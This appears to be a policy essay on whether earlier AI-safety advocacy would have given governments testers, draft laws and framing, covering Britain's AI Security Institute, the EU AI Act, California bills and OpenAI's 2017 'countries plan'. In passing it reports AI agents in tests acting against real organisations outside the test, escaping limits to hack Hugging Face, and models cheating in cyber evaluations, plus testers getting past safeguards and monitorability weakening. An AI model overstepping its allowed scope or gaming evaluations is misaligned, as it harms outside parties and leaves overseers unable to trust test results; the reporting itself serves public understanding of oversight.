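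The team's output is better evidence of its ability to do the job, which none of these numbers measures. By the time of the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the Taskforce had become a permanent institute, called the AI Safety Institute until it was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It had tested a frontier model before the developer released it, and had published results from tests of released models, covering hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and how easily users could get round the safeguards. It had also given away Inspect, the software it used to run such tests. Hogarth was reporting on his own success, but outsiders could download Inspect and judge it themselves.

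He had a lot of help. Sunak released the head of his domestic private office to run the Taskforce, and announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI would give it deep access to their models. Few new government bodies start with that much of a prime minister's attention. Still, Britain filled most of the gap at a low cost by the standards of a national budget, so the claim is weak on the third part of the test.

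The AI safety community supplied some of the Taskforce's people. The first recruits had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, and also at the safety organisations Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The first partners included ARC Evals, which later became METR, and a group at Matheny's RAND. Jade Leung, who joined in October 2023 and became chief technology officer, had worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute and then at OpenAI. Some of the people who hadn't been pressing governments about AGI had been learning how to test for it, and they were available when a government wanted testers.

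The main thing Britain lost by starting in 2023 was the chance to test about a year's worth of frontier models. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals tested it for dangerous autonomy by arrangement with the company, and no British official was in a position to repeat the work. AISI's later measurements suggest that this did little harm. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release of December 2025, reports that models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. Earlier tests would therefore probably have found little hacking ability, though hacking is only one of the dangers and nobody could have been sure of the result before running the tests.

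### Whether anyone would have paid for it sooner

It is harder to judge whether talking to governments earlier would have produced such a team. ChatGPT let ministers try the technology themselves. Without it, an advocate would have had to ask the Treasury to compete with Google for staff to examine systems that mostly produced strange text.

Two documents from 2021 suggest how an early warning would have gone. In August Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, which proposed that governments build the capacity to measure what AI systems can do. The following month, in one sentence of its National AI Strategy, the British government said it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. Rajkumar didn't start work for another 19 months. One paper and one sentence aren't a campaign, and ministers might have moved faster if dozens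 of researchers had made the case to them in person. But this is about the closest Britain came to a trial of early warning, and it didn't produce a team.

There were also fewer people to hire. Redwood Research, ARC and the Center for AI Safety all started in 2021 or 2022. Hilton estimates that about 300 people worldwide were doing technical safety research at the start of 2023, so AISI's 30 researchers were equal to a tenth of the field. In 2014 a government team of that size would probably have outnumbered the field. A ministry could have recruited machine-learning academics instead, but they would have had no methods for testing dangerous capabilities, because hardly anyone had developed any.

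The critics have a good reply, and Rajkumar's work supports it. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar, a PhD student who had been there for about five months, had "materially influenced many of the bold efforts" Britain was making on frontier AI safety. If one student could do that much, two or three people like him, hired in 2019 to read the papers and keep ministers informed, might have done a fair amount too. They would have cost almost nothing, and they could also have started on the slow administrative work, such as setting pay scales that would attract engineers and arranging a quick route through security vetting. Hogarth left it to the reader "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome", which suggests that there was plenty.

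Asking governments to hire a few people who understand machine learning is a routine request that doesn't require explaining AGI's strategic power, so even someone afraid of setting off a race could have made it in 2018. Whittlestone makes a similar point about the present in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. She argues that the ability to monitor AI also serves governments that care mainly about innovation or national security, so advocates can honestly recommend it on those grounds. If the community didn't ask for technical staff often enough, fear of a race isn't much of an explanation, and Flynn's "wide consensus" against proposing concrete policy looks like a better one.

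The AI safety community's early silence probably deprived governments of a handful of well-placed people, rather than of a British AISI five years early.

### Washington and Brussels

By comparison, the United States government heard the same warnings in the same year and did much less about them. In November 2023 it announced its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement standards. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI.

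Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts that at about one-eighth of the yearly budget of its British counterpart, AISI, which would make the British figure roughly $80 million. The gap is growing. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. AISI may spend that over several years, but the increase is still many times the American centre's annual funding.

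Besides its money problems, the centre has had trouble keeping a director. According to ABC News, a new director lasted only days in April 2026, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians soften the findings, though others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

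Some members of Congress want to fix this. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law with $20 million a year. Obernolte called that sum insufficient and offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers, even though the centre was in its third year.

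It would be very hard to blame any of this on the safety community's silence in 2016. By 2026 American politicians had been hearing about catastrophic AI risk for more than three years, and even OpenAI was asking them to give the centre more support. They had the information and could have afforded the staff. Britain and the United States founded their institutes within days of each other, and the institutes now differ mainly because the two countries' leaders wanted different things. This weakens the claim that talking to governments earlier would have filled the gap, since the effect would have depended on who was in office. For example, an advocate who got into Downing Street in 2018 would have found Theresa May's government preoccupied with Brexit.

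The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, mainly to carry out the AI Act, and said that May that the office would employ more than 140 people. Britain's AISI, which had no statute to enforce, had a team of 30 at the time, all of them technical researchers. The AI Office's 140 were to include lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technologists, because enforcing a statute requires all of them. Its total headcount therefore doesn't show whether it could examine a new model in technical detail.

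Policymakers' interest in AI safety has also "waxed and waned dramatically", Whittlestone writes. Her example is the series of summits that Britain began in November 2023 as an "AI Safety Summit", which had become an "AI Action Summit" by the time it reached Paris in early 2025. One of her recommendations is to accept these swings and use the quiet periods to prepare policies for the next rise. Interest had risen again by late 2026. Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister that July, said in November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

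These swings make it harder to estimate how much an earlier start would have helped. A unit founded in 2017 might have lost its budget by 2020, with little to show for its work and a pandemic under way. But AISI has outlasted the government that created it, a change of governing party and the slump in interest around the Paris summit, and it kept testing after a one-word change to its name. An institution with staff and a track record is harder to drop than a minister's enthusiasm, which is the best argument for having founded one early, even a tiny one.

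### What the British testers can do now

In December 2025 the government said that AISI's testing team was the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. Its work a year later is a long way from the question-and-answer tests of 2023. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a cyber range, which is a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. AISI built it in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ. An earlier range had been small and weakly defended, and in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through it. Zero Energy, the new one, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. (No human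 defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.)

To build that test, the AI Security Institute needed people who could design a realistic network without leaving an obvious vulnerability in it, and who could then follow an AI through an attack they hadn't thought of. A day later, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, partly from its own testing of unreleased models, that several of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. The department could not have done either piece of work in June 2023.

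The findings also reach the prime minister. At the end of November AISI's directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and Burnham read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee. The directors were highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also told him that no reliable evidence shows today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, but he had government scientists to check what he heard from the industry, whereas Sunak had almost none in the spring of 2023.

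Having capable testers also creates dangers. During a cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026, AI agents that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had given internet access took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says AISI could resume most of its testing by the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. A government with no testers would have avoided this accident, but it also wouldn't have learned from it.

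The tests are also getting harder to run well. The AI Security Institute reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It has also found that a model's measured ability depends on how much computing power the tester lets it use during the test. If a tester can afford an hour of a model's time and a criminal group can afford a week, the tester's report will make the model look safer than it is. A small budget can therefore lead to false reassurance as well as fewer tests, which is worrying for a centre with $10 million a year.

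In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, while the cost of computing kept rising (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Hiring more people wouldn't give them that time back, because the companies decide when to hand over a model and when to release it.

### What still depends on the companies

Britain now has the staff and much of the computing power, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) still depends on voluntary agreements with companies for access to unreleased models. In September 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It extended a partnership with Google DeepMind that December and began one with Microsoft in May 2026.

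How much a government needs companies' cooperation depends on the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and test it without permission. AISI estimated in 2026 that two leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So even if every company stopped cooperating, a government with good staff could still study models close to the frontier of six months earlier. It could also test the newest closed models once they were on sale, as AISI did in April 2024.

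An uninvited tester would lose the early access that could stop a dangerous release, as well as access to versions with the safeguards switched off. The Zero Energy tests used those versions because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability when it refuses to hack. AISI's specialists can usually get past the safeguards, but by late 2025 this took them several hours, up from minutes on an earlier generation of models. Better safeguards therefore make uninvited testing harder, although they benefit everyone else.

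Members of Parliament have noticed the dependence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then asked the AI minister in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether the government still thinks the companies' voluntary commitments are sufficient or is considering statutory requirements. More staff in 2018 wouldn't have settled that question by themselves, because government engineers have no more right than anyone else to see an unreleased model.

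Money and people also tie the government to AI companies. The budget package that gave AISI its extra £120 million included £100 million for a new laboratory that will apply AI to detecting biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. In her letter, Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford, who was vice-chair of the Taskforce's first advisory board, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Paul Christiano sat on the same advisory board in 2023 and has since joined OpenAI's board. Two of the seven people Hogarth named as the government's first outside advisers on frontier AI have therefore taken roles at these companies.

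## What draft laws show about regulatory groundwork

Government engineers can examine an unreleased model against its developer's wishes only if a law already lets them. The European Union has such a law, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine the companies behind them up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Congress has given no American agency similar powers.

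Critics of the restraint say governments lacked this groundwork in 2023 because the people who expected AGI had never offered them any. This claim is easier to check than most of the critics' other claims, because draft laws are dated and people who want to change a law usually put their requests in writing.

### The hole in the AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying models alone. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, contrasts a system that screens job applicants, which could have faced strict obligations, with a spam filter, which wouldn't. (Risto Uuk runs European policy at the Future of Life Institute, or FLI, and took part in the debate he describes.) GPT-3 didn't fit this scheme because its customers could use it to screen applicants, filter spam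 or do nearly anything else that involved text. The proposal had no provisions for such general-purpose AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*.

Objections arrived within four months. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) came out on 4 August. Eryk (2021) explained in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* that FLI wanted developers to assess all of a system's risks instead of classifying it by a single use. Otherwise the law might cover an AI that graded students but not the same AI when it gave biased recommendations in their teaching materials. Six days later, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) published comments from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. The colleagues included Haydn Belfield,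 who later told Campos that governments were bound to become central players.

The first official response took the opposite approach. Member states' governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, under a chair that changes every six months, and Slovenia held the chair in late 2021. Its compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an article under which selling or using a general-purpose system would trigger none of the Act's requirements. Uuk now describes this as the earliest hint that the Act's structure had a gap, but that description is generous, because Slovenia mentioned general-purpose AI mainly to exempt it.

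FLI continued to press the issue in March 2022, when its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2022) put general-purpose systems at the top of a list that also covered whistleblowers and public-sector capacity. Later that month its president, Max Tegmark, told a hearing at the European Parliament that these systems should have to meet the Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported that others at the hearing agreed. Catelijne Muller, who heads the responsible-AI group ALLAI, said that, as with a chemical, you are responsible for such a system even if you don't know what people will use it for. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known academics worried about AGI, said many researchers found the exemption puzzling.

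By May FLI was writing the law itself. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) offered four new articles, worded so that a negotiator could paste them in:

- a definition of a general-purpose AI system;
- a list of duties for its provider, including the ones Tegmark had asked for and an assessment of foreseeable misuse;
- a check by an outside body before the system went on sale;
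- a rule for deciding who counts as the provider when one company adapts another's system.

France, which had taken over the chair from Slovenia, proposed that same month to bring general-purpose AI into the Act. Its text required developers to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain a risk management system. Jones (2022) announced in the *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* that France was backing a major FLI position.

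### How much of it was FLI's doing

A lobby group's newsletter is weak evidence of the group's own influence, but there is some outside support. According to a summary by NEWS.am, *Politico* reported after Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022 that FLI had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act. The report quoted Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German conservative in the Parliament, who found FLI's people pragmatic and competent, if sometimes a bit too worried about technology.

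But FLI wasn't alone. It had borrowed one of its main arguments from ALLAI, which was that exempting general-purpose systems would leave small European firms to make American models comply with the law. AI ethics researchers, including Amba Kak and Timnit Gebru, also argued against an exemption in the AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*, which had more than 50 signatories. Somebody would probably have raised the problem even if FLI had stayed out of Brussels, but FLI added persistence and text that was ready to use.

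The Council's ambassadors unanimously agreed on a version of the text on 18 November 2022, 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore can't explain the Council's change of mind, which people sometimes date to just after the launch because ministers formally approved the text, unchanged, on 6 December.

That version, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems only in principle. It left a later measure to specify how, after a consultation and an impact assessment. The following February, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks corporate lobbying in Brussels, concluded in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that the Council and the Parliament had both postponed the question after heavy lobbying by technology companies.

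ChatGPT made it hard to keep postponing. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a position that put specific duties on providers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build. This time France resisted. It had hopes for Mistral, a start-up founded that May, and called the proposed duties too stringent, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that Germany, Italy and Spain also challenged the Parliament's position that autumn. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

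The early advocacy may have mattered most here. If Slovenia's exemption had still been the Council's agreed position in the autumn of 2023, the governments that disliked the Parliament's rules would only have had to defend it. But a year earlier, they had all accepted that developers of general-purpose AI should have some duties.

Under the final law, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they are among the riskiest. Providers of the most capable models must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect their models from hackers. FLI didn't get the check by an outside body before sale that it wanted, but it did get its way on a definition.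 Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, had wanted foundation models and generative AI treated as kinds of general-purpose AI, and Gstrein and colleagues note that the final text dropped the separate categories.

The EU is using the law's powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had signed the Cambridge submission with Belfield, chairs the independent scientific panel that advises the Office.

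The Commission could enforce the rules two days short of five years after FLI's first submission. Campos had argued in 2022 that laws arrive too slowly to matter if AGI is near. But the delay is also a reason to start early, because a lobbyist who began only when ChatGPT came out and needed just as long would be waiting until late 2027.

### Two people and no mention of AGI

Hardly anyone did this work. Brakel and Uuk were FLI's whole EU team when they answered questions from effective altruists in *AMA* in January 2022, and both had been hired the year before. They said the biggest bottleneck was how few people worked on these issues. They also complained that too little research both considered the long term and was practical enough to use.

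FLI openly told that audience that existential risk from AI was among its reasons for being in Brussels. Four months later, it justified its draft articles on other grounds. It warned about models that spread extremist content or showed anti-Muslim bias, and about small firms being liable for someone else's product. It mentioned that GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned to write simple programs, but it didn't mention AGI or extinction.

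FLI made no secret of its official name for its cause, and Brakel thought that work on present harms and future dangers could be done together, though one could still call the approach evasive. It worked without anyone telling a minister that AGI would be a source of national power, so someone who feared a race could have joined FLI's team in 2021 with a clear conscience. That fear therefore explains the lack of colleagues no better than it explains the lack of technical staff.

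Brussels was also an unusually easy place to do this. The Commission had already drafted a long law, and hundreds of officials were working on it, so two people could concentrate on one gap in it. Washington had no such law to amend. FLI's American staff spent the spring of 2022 asking Congress for more money for safety research and advising on a risk framework at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Jones. Companies could ignore that framework, and a reporter who covered it that May pointed out that it did not address AGI directly.

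### An order that lasted less than 15 months

The United States got its first binding rule on frontier models on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. No known model had yet been trained with that much computation. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for legal authority, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry.

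*Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July (2023) by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including Jess Whittlestone and Jade Leung, had offered the same threshold, 10^26 operations, as an example of where a regulator might draw the line. The White House may have reached the figure independently, since it is the first round number above the largest training runs of the time. Either way, the order came less than four months after the paper and less than a year after ChatGPT, which suggests that a government can put the text of a rule together quickly when it wants one.

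Keeping the rule was harder. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finalized the regulation when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order that day, which he could do without Congress because Biden had issued it without Congress.

The threshold outlived the order, because California's legislators had put the same number in their own bill.

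### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of its sponsors. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

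Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. His position was close to the European Commission's in 2021, that the law should regulate uses rather than models. The Council and the Parliament had spent two and a half years moving away from that principle.

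Wiener tried again with SB 53 early in 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. In between, an expert panel Newsom had appointed recommended more transparency from the companies. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It drops the audits and the shutdown requirement but still uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

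| Measure | First proposal | Outcome | Time taken | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose AI | August 2021 | Deal in December 2023, enforceable in August 2026 | 28 months to the deal, five years to enforcement | A law was already under way, and ChatGPT added urgency |
| US reporting rule | July 2023, for the threshold | Order in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | Under 4 months to the order | The president could act alone, and so could his successor |
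| SB 1047 | February 2024 | Veto in September 2024 | Under 8 months | The governor rejected regulation by model size, amid industry opposition |
| SB 53 | Early 2025 | Law in September 2025 | About 9 months | It asked for much less |

SB 53 probably passed so smoothly in part because of SB 1047, which looks like a complete defeat in that table. Through the failed bill, Wiener's staff and their allies had settled definitions, heard the objections and learned what Newsom wouldn't sign. They did this in under 20 months, which makes it harder to argue that the same work in 2018 would have been worth a great deal, particularly as no company then had a frontier safety framework and nobody could have said what one should contain.

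### Ideas without advocates

The commenter at an AI company wished the community had kept some "huge asks" ready for 2023, and was right that it had few. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus even on whether it was good or bad to hasten AI. He didn't list policies that he "tentatively" thought would help until 2023. It is unsurprising that Congress had no list before then if the field's main funder didn't have one.

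The shortage of written proposals didn't last. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for licensing advanced models. In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group, released a full model bill that would have created a federal permit system, but Congress passed neither proposal.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that the real shortage was of people to promote the ideas. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, based on the websites and LinkedIn pages of American organisations. He thought the ratio should be reversed, because research helps only by making advocates more effective and so does little good when there are hardly any of them. He compared this to a building site, where one surveyor is useful to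 a thousand builders, but a crew of two will build few houses if one of them only surveys.

His figures are rough, and he had a stake in them. Most of the field's big donors had turned his group down, and he expected its staff to need new jobs soon. He left the group's ten staff out of the count, and including them would have brought the number of advocates to about 66. He kept his list private, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason to ask. But he did allow somewhat for researchers who also talk to officials. If each spent a tenth of their time on it and was half as effective per hour as a professional, the ratio would still be nearly three to one.

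The trouble is that he described most of the research as abstract and said it didn't comment on any particular law. Two hundred people who rarely discuss a specific law won't produce many bills, so the community could have been short of drafts as well as advocates. He thought the basic proposals were simple enough that this didn't matter much. Before releasing a billion-dollar model, a company should have to satisfy somebody besides its own chief executive, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator. That principle is sound, but the two years of argument in Brussels were about the details it leaves open.

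Green-Lowe's better point is that an executive order can't have sponsors from both parties, which he had advised people to require before endorsing a bill. One reader of his essays thought that safety advocates' work with the Biden administration on technocratic measures had by itself turned Republicans against a subject that used to be fairly neutral. Green-Lowe thought the opposition was shallower. The Republican staffers he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risk, and were waiting to find out what the new administration thought.

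The most plausible damage the silence did to American law was the loss of a chance to win early Republican support for AI safety. Trump was president from 2017 to 2021, in the middle of the quiet years. If a few Republicans had put their names to a modest AI safety bill then, it would have been difficult to dismiss the whole subject later as Biden's. They might not have signed on, and Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law, which had far more voters behind it. But very few people were trying to persuade them.

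### Would the rules have come anyway?

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, told effective altruists in late 2023 that substantial regulation would probably arrive by default. He thought the community had implicitly assumed, in its stories about the future, that everyone else would overlook the danger. By then Biden had signed an executive order on AI, Britain had held a summit, and Congress was holding hearings, while AI was still fairly harmless. Barnett attributed this to better language models rather than to any special push from effective altruists. He expected the rules to get stricter as the systems got stronger, so he urged people to worry more about the quality of regulation than about whether there would be any.

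If he was right, an early campaign would have been mostly wasted effort, and the silence cost little in this respect.

He was right that governments would pay attention, and Europe has passed a substantial law, but it didn't get that law "by default". The Council reversed its exemption before ChatGPT existed, after FLI and others had spent a year asking it to. In California, a safety organisation sponsored the bill that failed and prepared the way for the one that passed.

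The American federal record supports his argument less well. The order he cited as a clear sign lasted less than 15 months, and federal rules became weaker in 2025 even as AI improved enormously. That year the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for a decade, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. States kept regulating AI, and in June 2026 FLI's newsletter reported that Illinois had passed what the newsletter called America's strongest AI safety bill.

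Barnett's only precise forecast gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by AI systems. That could easily still happen. But he also feared that governments would rush into badly designed rules, and so far Washington has mostly erred by doing too little.

### The state of play in December 2026

The closest thing to a federal regime is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

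So the companies are supposed to have their auditors a month before anyone has settled the standards. This is the kind of gap in regulatory groundwork that the critics have in mind, but it is hard to trace it back to 2016. Auditors of a frontier lab need to know what good controls look like, and people have been learning that since 2023 by watching the labs try. Europe used that time to draft a code of practice for the AI Act, with help from nearly a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, as Uuk notes, while Meta refused.

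In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes measures that go well beyond the accord. Besides outside testing and government power to block risky training, he wants Congress to require risk assessments and evaluators inside the labs. He would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

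Little of this was new in 2026. FLI had asked for outside assessment in its draft articles of May 2022, and SB 1047 would have required audits. The waiting period is new, but it responds to AI systems that help build their successors, which nobody could have regulated sensibly in 2018. Congress has had usable drafts of most of the rest since 2023 or 2024. It lacks enough members willing to vote for them and a president willing to sign them. I think this is mostly due to opposition from companies and politicians who have heard the case and don't accept it.

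The early silence still did harm, mainly by losing time and Republican support. In Europe, two people were enough to make a difference, and ten might have won the outside checks that FLI failed to get. In Washington, the missing draft laws took little effort to write, and people wrote them within about a year and a half of ChatGPT's release.

Green-Lowe said his group's main strategy had been to have a bill ready and wait for a crisis that would make Congress want it. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to the kind of crisis such a group would have been waiting for, but the accord that followed in September was voluntary.

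## What speeches and official reports show about the first frame

Critics of the early silence argue that so many politicians rejected the case for regulating AGI because, by the time safety advocates reached them, people who wanted money from them had already taught them to see AGI as a contest with China. Governments can hire engineers and copy draft laws, but a first impression is harder to undo, so this could be the most serious of the four alleged harms.

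The charge holds only if someone persuaded officials to see AI as a race before anyone warned them about the danger, that view lasted, and safety people could have prevented it. There is good evidence that someone tried to promote this view early, but much less that it lasted or that an earlier warning would have stopped it.

### "I've heard things"

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke to more than 100 people connected to him. Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* summarises the episode most relevant to the critics' claim. In meetings with American intelligence officials from 2017 on, Altman repeatedly claimed that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way. He wanted the government to give OpenAI billions of dollars so that it could keep up. When the officials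 asked how he knew, he answered, "I've heard things."

*Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he also promised them proof that never came. Intelligence officials looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project. One official told the reporters that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Altman may have been exaggerating something real. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the think tank that Matheny founded, describes the plan as aspirational. The plan was public and dealt with AI in general, but someone in Silicon Valley who heard about it third-hand could have turned it into a crash programme to build AGI. Still, Altman was talking to people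 whose job was to know what China was doing, and he couldn't back up what he told them.

The pitch fits the critics' story closely, except that it seems to have failed. OpenAI got its first billion dollars of outside investment from Microsoft in 2019, not from Washington. The officials probably knew very little about AGI, but they knew a lot about China and could check that part of the claim, which made them suspicious of the rest.

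Altman also gave different audiences different accounts of AGI. Kanchwala reports that he stressed national competition to officials, and danger and international coordination to people who cared about safety. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz quoted a May 2015 email in which Altman told Elon Musk that AI needed a Manhattan Project. Marantz said that when Altman used this analogy, he compared China to the Nazis when discussing national security and Google to the Nazis when discussing business.

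### The countries plan

In 2017 OpenAI was also arguing internally about how to pay for AGI. Page Hedley, its policy and ethics adviser, proposed an international body that would help countries cooperate on safety and avoid a nuclear-style arms race. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, countered with what staff came to call the "countries plan". Under this plan, as Landymore recounts it, OpenAI would play world powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for its technology.

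Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described this as a "prisoner's dilemma". All the governments might be better off if none of them paid. But a government that refused would have to worry that a rival had paid and would get AGI first, so each would feel it had to contribute. Clark said the plan "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". A company that did this would be deliberately creating a race between states to raise money from them.

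The journalist Kevin Roose told the story again in *The Atlantic* that September, after interviewing more than 150 people. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese-language summary of his article by 龙, attributes the plan to Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder. They reasoned that AGI mattered so much to national security that governments would eventually take it from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it to them in advance and use the money for development. In December 2017 Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic, wrote to them and other executives to protest that the plan would worsen an arms race, might lead to human-rights atrocities and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

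OpenAI disputes how serious this was. It told Farrow and Marantz that the plan was one of many ideas it had considered for a time. Marantz said OpenAI also defended itself by saying it had talked about giving AGI to countries, not selling it. A spokesperson later told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese summary of Roose's article, published by 量子位, gives this some support. It says the plan began as an alliance of countries that would develop AGI together, share the benefits and manage the risks, and only later turned into governments paying for priority access.

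These replies are consistent if giving a country AGI in return for funding doesn't count as selling it. Clark's description makes that hard to accept. The reports also differ on why the plan ended. *The New Yorker* reports that OpenAI dropped it after employees threatened to quit, while Roose reports that it lapsed when Microsoft's money arrived.

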